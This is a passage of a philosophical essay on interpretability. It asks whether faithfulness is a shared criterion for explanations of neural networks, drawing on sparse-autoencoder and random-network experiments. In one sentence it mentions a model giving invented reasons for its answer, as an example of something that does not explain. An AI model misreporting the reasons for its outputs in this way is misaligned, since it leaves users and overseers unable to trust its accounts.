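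They then trained sparse autoencoders on real language models while keeping some parts random or close to random. These autoencoders did nearly as well as normal ones at producing interpretable features (0.87 against 0.90). They did just as well in a test that changed the features to edit the model's output (0.73 against 0.72), so even an intervention did not reveal the problem. However, the loosest restriction let each feature's direction turn by up to 37 degrees during training, which leaves considerable room for learning.

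### Three views of faithfulness

On the most favourable view, faithfulness is a shared criterion, in the sense that what an explanation claims about its explanandum must be true within the approximations it states. The circuit, the matched algorithm, the loan explanation and the lower bound can all meet this standard. The criterion also excludes some things that don't explain, such as a model's invented reasons for its answer, or the claim that a saliency map shows what a network has learned when the map would be the same for any network.

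The cluster theorist's best reply is that the phrase "within the approximations it states" makes the criterion too weak. If an explanation may contain falsehoods as long as it reaches accurate conclusions, perhaps the criterion requires only that it contain some truth, which Rice and Rohwer accept and regard as trivial. But being right about what the outcome depends on is a stronger requirement. The lender's account of the applicant's savings doesn't meet it, even if much else in the account is true.

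Someone could instead accept that all explanations must be faithful but argue that faithfulness isn't enough to distinguish them from other things. The copy of the weights, the accuracy score and the description of a random network can all be faithful without being explanations. The cluster theorist can agree and add that the overlapping sets of features distinguish explanations from other things that are faithful.

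However, we can combine faithfulness with counterfactual dependence by requiring an explanation to show correctly what its explanandum depends on. This excludes the accuracy score and a probe result without an intervention. The two criteria are not independent, because nobody can correctly show a dependence that doesn't exist. When we put D outside the brackets in the formula for the four cases, we already required the explanation to be right about the dependence. The copy of the weights still meets this requirement, so other features are needed to exclude it.

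Faithfulness may itself be a cluster concept. A circuit can match a model's outputs without matching its steps, and the loan explanation can't be used in place of the model at all. The cluster theorist can argue that if no single test of faithfulness applies to every explanation, calling them all faithful doesn't show that they share a criterion.

The view that faithfulness is itself a cluster has the least support, because it treats different tests as different properties. We check a weather forecast by waiting for the weather and a train timetable by going to the station, but both are accurate if what they claim is true. The cluster theorist could reply that truth in this sense applies to any statement, so we learn nothing about explanation in particular from it. That is a good reply, but it supports calling faithfulness a thin concept rather than a cluster.

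### What tests can decide

A test can show that a particular account is false, or that a method gives the same result whatever a network has learned. It can also refute a proposed sufficient condition. For example, Heap and colleagues' random networks are counterexamples to the claim that any description with a high interpretability score explains something a network has learned, because those networks have learned nothing.

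No test can decide whether a copy of the weights is a bad explanation or not an explanation at all, because both sides already agree on how the copy will perform. The same is true of a circuit that keeps 87% of a model's preference. Another experiment might change the percentage, but we couldn't use it to determine how much is enough.

A monist and a cluster theorist could therefore accept every result from these tests and still disagree. A better challenge to the monist would be an account that researchers still consider an explanation of a model's behaviour after learning that it is wrong about what the behaviour depends on. Faithfulness tests are unlikely to produce such an example, because researchers use them to decide which accounts to reject.
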